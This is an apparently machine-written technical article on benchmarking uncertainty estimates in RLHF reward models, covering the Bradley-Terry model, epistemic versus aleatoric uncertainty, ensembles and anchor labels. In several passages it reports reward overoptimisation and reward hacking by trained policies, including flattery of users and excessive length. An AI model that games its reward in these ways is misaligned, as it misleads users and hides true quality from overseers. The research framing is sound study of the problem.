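# Benchmarking uncertainty estimates in reward models for preference learning

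## Reward models and the uses of their uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards the responses people favour. The scores are estimates from a limited number of human judgements, and some of them are badly wrong. Several methods therefore make a reward model output a second number, an uncertainty estimate, which should be large when the score is unreliable. Researchers have only recently begun to compare methods by how well these estimates identify unreliable scores, which is a separate question from how accurate the scores are.

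### From preference pairs to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF starts from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so ranking produces data much faster than comparing one pair at a time. For the reward model, the team took a language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed the final layer, which produces words, and trained the model to output a single number instead. The underlying pretrained language model, called the backbone, produces the internal representation of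 the text from which that number is computed.

Training needs a link between scores and choices. Nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it assumes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

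The cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For each pair, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the labeller chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss. How strongly a pair pushes the score difference up or down is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B. If a hundred people judged this pair and 73 of them chose A, a score difference of about 1 would give the lowest possible loss. In that sense, the probability is a forecast of how often people will choose A.

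Human labellers often disagree about which of two responses is better. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives a usual range of 60 to 75%. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labeller groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of groups they had not seen with 69.6%. A reward model that misjudges more than a quarter of its pairs may therefore predict a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would.

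### What the scores are for, and how they fail

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is then called the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty equal to a coefficient τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) still presents reward modelling, followed by rejection sampling (a close relative of best-of-n)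 and then reinforcement learning, as the core of the standard recipe.

Both procedures search for high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search finds more overrated responses. Overoptimisation begins when these responses dominate, so that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery of the user and excessive length among its documented symptoms.

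Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called a gold reward model. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose to a peak and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the small reward model's size and training data. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this form from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

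More preference data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The divergence that a dataset can support therefore grows only with that logarithm, and doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 to it. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. However, their proof assumes that pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, and an uncertainty estimate could provide such information.

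### Two kinds of uncertainty

An ordinary reward model outputs a single number for a response, whether the response resembles thousands of its training examples or none of them. Hahami and colleagues write that scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood "provide no uncertainty". The lack of an uncertainty estimate matters most during optimisation, which tends to move the policy towards responses unlike any the labellers saw.

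The Bradley-Terry probability expresses doubt about the label, with 0.5 meaning a toss-up, but it does not show how reliable that probability is, and the 0.5 is itself an estimate that may be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow an example of this difference from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day she can be very unsure of her best estimate of 20%.

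Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data of the same kind would not remove. The standard example is a coin flip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili will give each answer a probability of one half, the same as for the coin, but can look up the answer in a dictionary.

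Annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair, and found real disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53, and the annotators split over how much detail they wanted. More labels from the same population would measure that split more precisely but would not remove it.

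The usual probabilities do not reflect even annotator disagreement well. Zhang and colleagues tested a strong public reward model with 27 billion parameters. On pairs with high agreement among the annotators, it gave its higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.84. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 0.76, although an accurate probability would have been close to 0.5.

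### Two uses for an uncertainty estimate

One use of uncertainty estimates is to decide which pairs to label. Human judgements are expensive, and labelling a pair whose outcome the reward model already predicts reliably adds little. An acquisition rule uses rewards and uncertainty estimates to choose the next pair to label. A rule that selects pairs with probabilities near 0.5 will keep selecting the necklace question, because its probability stays near 0.5 however many labels are collected. A rule based on epistemic uncertainty would stop selecting it once the split was well measured.

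The other use is to discard responses with uncertain rewards from training, or to lower those rewards in proportion to the uncertainty. Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 with an uncertainty estimate of 1.5, and another has a reward of 1.6 with an estimate of 0.2. If the system subtracts β times the uncertainty, with the scaling factor β set to 1, the first reward falls to 0.5 and the second to 1.4, so the second response ranks higher. With β at 0.2, the first stays ahead, at 1.70 against 1.56. The confidence bounds are the reward plus and minus β times its uncertainty estimate, so this penalty amounts to using the lower bound in place of the reward.

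These uses make different demands on the estimate, and one that is good enough for choosing which pairs to label could easily be useless in a penalty. If every uncertainty estimate were multiplied by ten, a rule that labels the most uncertain pairs would choose the same pairs, but a penalty with the same β would behave quite differently. Labelling by uncertainty alone requires only that the estimates be in the right order, while a penalty also requires that they be the right size relative to the rewards. The two uses also involve different responses. A labelling rule works on an existing pool of candidate pairs, whereas a penalty has to work on whatever the policy has learned to write since training began.

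### What the standard benchmarks measure

The best-known tests of reward models do not examine uncertainty estimates. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first general benchmark for reward models. It contains 2,985 prompts in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and the reward model wins when it scores the chosen one higher. Random scoring wins half the time. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason behind the label, such as a correct program and the same program with a bug, so that a good reward model could in principle win every time. The labels are therefore much cleaner than most reward model training data.

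*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, on which models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them new prompts from real users. In five domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to testing confidence. Its questions have several equally good answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Ties still tests only the rewards, not an uncertainty estimate, and it has only 102 prompts. Both benchmarks remain in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both but leaves out Ties because it did not suit the paper's testing method.

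Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance in best-of-n sampling with 16 candidates, across 113 reward models. The scores correlated much less closely with results in reinforcement learning. Among the 17 reward models used for PPO training, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, provided that the reward model matched the training setup. Some of the top scorers failed to improve the policy because they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, such as another fine-tuned version of the same base model.

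Accuracy also doesn't measure how good a model's uncertainty estimates are. Two reward models could each judge 80 of 100 pairs correctly, with the first assigning high uncertainty to its 20 mistakes and low uncertainty to everything else, and the second doing the opposite. They would get the same score on either benchmark, but a penalty based on uncertainty would help with the first model and do harm with the second.

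### Results that cannot be compared

Researchers who propose uncertainty methods have had to devise their own tests. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles, several reward models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate, and judged them by the gold score of the final responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) includes ensembles among its baselines but evaluates every method by prediction error on the half of the samples with the lowest uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, counts incidents of reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what its designers intended, and reports up to 93.6% fewer in decision-making and simulated control tasks. Each result may be sound, but the results can't be converted into one another, so comparing them helps little in choosing a method.

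*RewardUQ* (2026) presents a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models. It is motivated by the observation that most studies adopt a single method without systematically evaluating it against the alternatives. A common framework has to fix what every method outputs, for instance a reward with an upper and a lower bound, and which preference data are used for training and testing. It also has to give all methods the same backbones, tuning effort and measures of success, since a difference in any of these could be mistaken for a difference between methods.

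## What a reward model can be uncertain about

The upper and lower bounds in a common framework can apply to any of three quantities: the reward of one response, the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt (the margin), or the label, meaning which of the two a person will choose. Uncertainty about one of these can be large while uncertainty about another is zero. The members of an ensemble may assign very different rewards to a response but the same margin between it and the other response. Even when they assign the same margin, the label can be uncertain, since a margin of 1 still means that 27 people in 100 choose the response with the lower reward.

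### The constant that comparisons leave open

In preference data, the zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards is arbitrary for each prompt separately, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt, subtract 7 from the reward of every response to another, and fit all the labels equally well. If x is the prompt and y the response, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) have the same likelihood for any function c.

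*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the scores behind a set of comparison probabilities, if such scores exist, are unique up to an additive constant. When people rank a single list of items, a convention can fix this constant. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to sum to zero. The items share a single constant only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Preference data for language models contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own constant.

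A network still outputs a definite number for every response. Its implied c(x) comes from the random starting weights, the regularisation and whatever the network carries over from other prompts. Ensemble members that differ only in c(x) disagree about something no labeller could settle. This spread fits neither of the usual definitions of uncertainty, because it is not randomness in the labels and more preference data of the same kind would not reduce it. Adding c(x) changes the reinforcement learning objective by the same amount whatever the policy writes, so the best policy stays the same. The spread causes problems only when a method counts it as uncertainty.

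### Single rewards and differences

Suppose that three ensemble members score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Response B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A minus B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each response has a standard deviation of 2, yet every member puts A ahead by exactly 1.

*RewardUQ* computes bounds on the preference probability from the separate intervals of the two rewards. With β = 2, A's interval runs from −1 to 7 and B's from −2 to 6. The largest plausible margin is 7 − (−2) = 9, and the smallest is −1 − 6 = −7. The logistic function turns these margins into bounds of about 0.9999 and 0.001, which exclude almost no probabilities. If the bounds are instead computed from the differences between the two rewards, the margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 0, and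 both bounds are 0.73.

The two calculations differ because the errors in the two rewards are correlated. If u(A) and u(B) are the uncertainty estimates of the rewards and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the uncertainty of the margin is:

u(A − B) = √(u(A)² + u(B)² − 2ρ·u(A)·u(B))

With both estimates at 2, a margin of 1 and β = 2, the correlation alone decides whether the bounds say anything useful:

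| Correlation ρ | Uncertainty of the margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.00 | 0.001 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Separate intervals give the same result as a correlation of −1, where the formula reduces to u(A) + u(B). This is the worst case, so the resulting bounds are never narrower than those computed from the differences with the same β. But we should expect a positive correlation, because both responses follow the same prompt and share the same c(x).

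Training can remove some of the shared error. *RewardUQ* adds a term to its ensembles' loss that centres the two rewards of each training pair on zero, and perfect centring would turn every member's scores in the example into 0.5 and −0.5. The problem is clearer in its Bayesian method, where the reward is a weighted sum of backbone features and the weights are learned from the differences between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every difference, so more data does not reduce the uncertainty about its weight. The method still includes that uncertainty in what it reports, because it computes uncertainty from the features of a single response. Applying the same formula to the difference between two responses' features would give the uncertainty of the margin directly.

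A shared error can also distort an uncertainty penalty. In the earlier penalty example, with β = 1, a reward of 2.0 with an uncertainty estimate of 1.5 ranked below a reward of 1.6 with an estimate of 0.2. Adding the same independent error in c(x), with a standard deviation of 3, to both rewards raises the estimates to 3.35 and 3.01. The penalised rewards become −1.35 and −1.41, so the riskier response now ranks first, even though the shared error has no bearing on which response is better. A system that discards the most uncertain responses across many prompts has a similar problem, since it may discard the prompts whose constants are most uncertain.

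### From the margin to the label

Uncertainty about the label includes the labeller's own randomness. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of A under one possible setting of the model's parameters θ. The total variance of the label then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_θ(p) + E_θ[p(1 − p)]

The first term is epistemic: it measures how much the probability varies between plausible settings of the parameters. The other is aleatoric, the average randomness that would remain if the parameters were known. A parallel formula uses entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits:

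H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + E_θ[H(Y | θ)]

Here I(Y; θ) is the mutual information, the number of bits we would expect to learn about the label if we knew the right parameters.

Two ensembles can both predict 0.5 on average but differ in epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the three members of one all give 0.5, while those of the other give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both ensembles have a total variance of 0.25 and a total entropy of 1 bit. All of this uncertainty is aleatoric in the first ensemble, but in the second the epistemic part is 0.107 of the 0.25 variance (dividing by the number of members), or 0.35 of the 1 bit. The ensemble that scored A at 1, 3 and 5 and B at 0, 2 and 4 has zero epistemic uncertainty about the label, because the constant cancels when the scores are subtracted and all three members give a probability of 0.73.

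These formulas still need to be accompanied by an estimate for the margin, because the logistic function compresses differences between large margins. If three ensemble members put a pair's margin at −2, 0 and 2, their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.31. If they put another pair's margin at 5, 7 and 9, the margins are just as spread out, but the standard deviation of the probabilities is only 0.003. A label on the second pair would give the ensemble very little information, so there is little reason to buy one. But the spread in the margins still matters when training a policy, because training trades reward against the KL penalty, and a gain of 5 can justify much less drift from the starting model than a gain of 9.

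### Where the label noise enters

*RewardUQ* assumes that every response has one fixed true reward. All the randomness in the labels then comes from the Bradley-Terry step, where a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73. Under this assumption, rewards have no aleatoric uncertainty, so any spread a method finds in them must be epistemic.

Other models give each reward its own noise. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and average the Bradley-Terry probability over the resulting normal distributions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, drop the logistic function and assume that a person picks whichever response has the higher noisy reward. If s(A) and s(B) are the standard deviations of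 the noise, this gives:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) places the randomness of preferences in the internal representation of the response, and the model's own ignorance in the weights of the final layer. In the normal-distribution models, more noise with the same margin moves the probability closer to 0.5.

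These models are closely related to Bradley-Terry, which can also be written as a model with noisy rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write it this way in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, with noise that follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as the special case in which the difference between two random scores follows a logistic distribution. The models differ mainly in whether the amount of noise can vary from one response to another. Bradley-Terry fixes it at the same level for every response, so it can express a split among annotators only by shrinking the margin. It therefore gives a margin near zero both to two dull, interchangeable answers and to two answers that sharply divide opinion.

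Some uses of uncertainty estimates don't require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that an agent forced to decide may not care where its uncertainty comes from. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) apply this view in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. They learn a mean and a spread from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and treat the spread as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement among three such models as epistemic. They concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart, but argue that a high value of either is reason enough to filter out a response. The distinction does matter when choosing what to label next, because new labels reduce only the epistemic part.

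### Why single labels barely separate noise from margin

Suppose the true reward margin of response A over response B is 2 and the noise in their rewards has a total variance of 4. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over this noise gives about 0.78. A margin of 1.25 with no noise gives nearly the same probability, and a slight adjustment to that margin would make the match exact. In either case, roughly 7,800 of 10,000 people judging the pair would choose A.

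Each pair normally has only one label, and training then raises the noise estimate wherever the model tends to be wrong, whether people disagree there or the model has failed to learn the pattern. For example, if the model gives the chosen response a margin of −2, its probability for the observed label is 0.12. Adding noise with a variance of 4 raises this probability to 0.22 and reduces the loss from 2.13 to 1.49. Where the model ranks the pair correctly, adding noise increases the loss.

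The tests by Sun and colleagues fit this reading. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, their uncertainty estimate rose until half were reversed and then fell, as an aleatoric estimate should. The estimate was also higher on legal questions and on Chinese and Japanese text, which were far from the training data, and they count this as success at detecting epistemic uncertainty. An estimate that rises with both noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs is useful as a warning, but a high value alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

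They also found that the raw standard deviation was misleading, because its size is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between the means. They replaced it with the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. This overlap stays the same if all means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same factor, so it avoids the problem of scale. But most of the other responses answer different prompts, so the overlap with them depends on the constants c(x), which preference data do not determine.

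Comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt carry more information than a single pair does. For example, if responses A, B and C have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and noise variances of 0.5, 3.5 and 0.5, the normal-distribution formula gives a 69% preference for A over B, 69% for B over C, and 98% for A over C. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the first two comparisons add up to give the third, which implies only 83% for A over C. The gap shows that B is unusually noisy. If all three variances were 0.5, the actual preference for A over C would be 98% and the implied one 97%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a general test, which is that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This test can't be applied to a dataset with one pair per prompt, because it has no loops.

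Scores that pass the test may still not measure what people value on reflection. The same work considers labellers with limited attention who otherwise fall back on a default, such as a preference for concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent a consistent default perfectly, which makes the default look like reward. Without further restrictions, the data are not enough to separate reward, attention and defaults.

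*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proposes training a model to jointly predict two independent labels for the same input. If the chance of A is known to be exactly 0.5, seeing one label should not change the prediction for the other. If everyone is known to prefer the same response, but not which one, the first label determines the second. The predicted covariance between the labels therefore equals the epistemic variance. For the ensemble with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the chance that two people both choose A is 0.357, against 0.25 if their choices were unrelated, and the difference of 0.107 is the epistemic term computed above. The paper proves that a model trained on only one label per input can estimate total uncertainty but cannot separate out the epistemic part.

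The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty then has to come from an assumption about how the data arise. *RewardUQ* makes the convenient assumption that the reward is fixed, but its epistemic label is correct only to the extent that this assumption holds. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly notes that the true value of aleatoric uncertainty can be measured only with a special set-up, such as repeated measurements or several human labellers. It also suggests an easy check, which is to retrain the model on the same data with different starting weights. If the aleatoric estimate changes between runs, it must include something besides noise.

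### Anchors and repeated annotation

Fang and colleagues show exactly what preferences cannot determine when each reward has its own normal noise. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Preferences therefore can't distinguish a margin of 1 with noise of 2 from a margin of 10 with noise of 20. Their proof uses one constant and one factor for the whole model, but each prompt could have its own because comparisons stay within prompts. The logistic version used by Sun and colleagues avoids this exact equivalence because the logistic step has a fixed scale, but the example with a probability of 0.78 shows that this helps little for a single pair.

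Their remedy is to add judgements of single responses. An anchor is a fixed threshold of quality, and an anchor label records whether a response passes it. With a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, let z(a) and z(b) be the points at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing each. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

s = (b − a) / (z(a) − z(b)) and r = a + s·z(a)

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes the upper one half the time has a mean reward of 1. If it passes the lower one 84% of the time, z(a) is 1 and z(b) is 0, so the noise is 2. If it passes the lower one 98% of the time, the noise is only 1. The upper threshold alone could not distinguish these cases. Thresholds that are too close together provide nearly the same information, and extreme ones put almost every response on the same side.

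Fang and colleagues combine the anchors with repeated annotation. Where several people judged a pair, the training target is the share who chose each response instead of the majority's choice. This share captures how divided people were, and the anchors set the zero point and scale. The error bound they prove depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so adding more preference pairs cannot make up for a lack of anchors.

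The theory holds up in simulation. On artificial data with known means and standard deviations, the method recovered both, and it outperformed the model without anchors even when 40% of the anchor labels were corrupted. The results on real data, from training on four datasets with split votes, are less clear. With a 3-billion-parameter backbone trained on one of these datasets, MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for the model with normal noise but no anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, Bradley-Terry reached 59.3%, while the two anchored versions with the clearest scores reached 56.3% and 58.2%. Training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, produced gains on both benchmarks.

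Higher accuracy does not show that the noise estimates are right. Existing preference data rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues made their own by thresholding scores from a strong public reward model or from language models acting as judges. Those scores carry a good deal of information about quality, and that information alone could raise accuracy. A more serious problem is that an external model's score for a given response is fixed, so whether it passes a threshold involves no randomness. The spread learned from such anchors reflects how badly the new model predicts another model's score, which is closer to ignorance than to disagreement among people. In the simulation, by contrast, the anchor labels came from the true noisy rewards. The most direct evidence from real data is that the strong correlation between means and standard deviations weakened when anchors were added.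 Collecting anchor labels from several people per response would be a much better test.

### Annotators who hold different values

The noise discussed so far is variation around one true reward. If annotators want different things, it is unclear what the true reward is. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, most obviously the annotator's identity. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose users are mostly well off. If information about grants for low-income students is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a nuisance and +10 to the 20% who benefit, its average value is +1.2. But only 20% of comparisons favour the information, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it a margin of −1.39, and more data would reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

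Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses, in general, by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. It is also provable that no method can always recover the ranking by the average value people assign to responses from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Epistemic uncertainty about the fitted reward can therefore fall to zero while the reward remains far from the average of what people want.

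Their own model estimates a distribution of rewards for each response, and they state that its spread does not represent uncertainty from limited data. They tested it on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two together. The spread thus reflected the conflict between the two criteria, although the model was given no information about it. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version of their model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Penalizing aleatoric spread can evidently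 be useful, even though a labelling rule should ignore that spread.

Separate reward distributions for each response still omit the correlation between their rewards. Suppose two detailed answers are identical except that one contains a typing error. People who like detail give the clean answer a reward of 4 and the other a 3, while people who like brevity give them 0 and −1. Everyone prefers the clean answer. But if half the annotators belong to each group, the rewards for each answer have a standard deviation of 2, and a model that draws the two rewards independently ranks the clean answer higher only 75% of the time. The three-member ensemble has the same problem, except that its rewards are correlated across models rather than people.

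Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, trace this loss to averaging over annotators separately for each response, which ignores that the same person judges many responses. They accept that this is not a problem when a system only needs to know how risky a single output is, as in much language-model training. They instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each meant to suit one group, without knowing who belongs to which group. They start from random candidates and repeatedly go through the preferences in a new random order. At each preference, they keep only the candidates that agree with it, or all the remaining ones if none does. Different orders favour different groups, so the surviving set stays varied.

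A set of reward models fit to different people's preferences looks like an ensemble, and the same formula measures its disagreement. But these models differ because they reflect different preferences, so with more labels they would settle on separate answers instead of converging.

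## How the main methods produce an uncertainty estimate

*RewardUQ* requires every method to output a reward r and an uncertainty estimate u for each response, which together give the confidence bounds r − βu and r + βu. Three of the four methods score the same response several times and take the standard deviation of the scores as u, while the fourth calculates u from a formula.

The scaling factor β also differs between methods. It is 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If a method's errors were normally distributed with standard deviation u, its bounds would contain the true reward 95% of the time with β = 2 and 38% of the time with β = 0.5. So in this framework β corrects the scale of u and does not represent a fixed level of confidence.

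### Small heads on a frozen backbone

The backbone turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers z. The simplest ensemble freezes the backbone and trains K = 20 small networks, called heads, each of which maps z to a reward. Each head has two layers of 128 units. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the 20 heads together have about 3 million parameters, compared with 600 million in the smallest backbone tested. The reward is the mean of the heads' rewards, and u is their standard deviation:

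r = (1/K) Σ r_k

u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) )

All the heads train on the same preference pairs, and only their random starting weights differ. If training erased every trace of those starting weights, the heads would agree everywhere and u would be zero. *RewardUQ* therefore adds two regularisation terms to the usual cross-entropy loss of each head:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/D)·‖θ − θ_start‖² + γ · average of (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

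Here θ is the head's list of D weights, and λ and γ set the strength of the two terms.

The λ term pulls each head back towards its own starting point. Its effect is easiest to see for a single weight. If the data pull the weight towards w* with strength c, and the term pulls it towards w_start with strength λ, the weight settles at:

(c·w* + λ·w_start) / (c + λ)

The heads differ only in w_start, so training shrinks their spread to λ/(c + λ) of its initial size. A tenth of the spread remains where the data pull nine times as hard as the term (c = 9λ), and all of it remains where the data do not pull at all (c = 0). The heads therefore disagree most where the preference pairs constrain them least, which is what we want from an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

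The γ term centres rewards on zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because the rewards for each prompt are defined only up to an arbitrary constant, which makes the minimum or median across ensemble members meaningless. If a head scores the preferred response 5 and the other 4, the term adds 0.81 to the loss with γ = 0.01, more than twice the cross-entropy of 0.31. Models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this term, because a rating scale already has a zero point.

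Centring makes rewards a poor measure of quality across prompts, because two excellent responses to one prompt and two terrible responses to another both end up with an average reward of zero. The term also applies only to training pairs, so the heads may still differ in the constant they add to rewards for a new prompt. *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial for avoiding inflated standard deviations, but γ = 0 was the best setting found in its search for three of the ten backbones.

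Adding more heads cannot reveal an error in the backbone they share. If a real citation and an invented one produce nearly the same embedding, all 20 heads will give the two responses nearly the same reward, and the estimated uncertainty will be low despite the error. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that ensemble members can share errors that come from pretraining. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when one of them picked the best of n responses, reward models with the same pretraining rated its picks higher than the others did. Those models were fully fine-tuned, so we should expect heads on a frozen backbone to share even more of its mistakes.

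### How precisely a few members measure disagreement

The standard deviation of a few rewards is a rough estimate. If the members' rewards for a response are normally distributed, the relative error of their variance is √(2/(K − 1)), as Hahami and colleagues point out. The table also shows the range that would contain 95% of the estimates of u if the true standard deviation were 1.

| Members K | Relative error of the variance | Range of u |
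|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 8 | 53% | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.68 to 1.31 |

With five members, two responses with the same true spread could easily get uncertainty estimates that differ several-fold. The error falls slowly as members are added, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. In practice, the order of the estimates is probably more accurate than the table suggests, because the same members score every response and the estimates for two similar responses tend to be wrong in the same direction.

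Adding members to an ensemble makes the estimate of its spread more precise, but does not make spread the right quantity to measure. Even with infinitely many heads, the spread would not reveal the invented citation.

The common output loses some information even when the ensemble is large. Hahami and colleagues describe an ensemble of ten in which eight members give a suspicious response a high reward and two give it a low one. If those rewards are 3 and −2, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.1. With β = 2, the bounds are −2.2 and 6.2. The lower bound is below every member's reward, and the upper bound is more than twice the highest. A mean and a symmetrical width do not show that the ensemble split into a large group and a small one, although that split may be the best evidence that something is wrong with the response. The common output also omits the correlation between the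 rewards of two responses, which can make the bounds on their margin far too wide.

### Adapters inside the backbone

Each member of the second ensemble changes the backbone's computations. Retraining eight complete copies would take a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a correction of rank 16, the setting used here, needs only 32,000. The ensemble has K = 8 members, each with its own LoRA adapter (its set of corrections) and linear head. It uses the same loss as the ensemble of small heads, with γ fixed at 0.01, and computes the mean and standard deviation in the same way.

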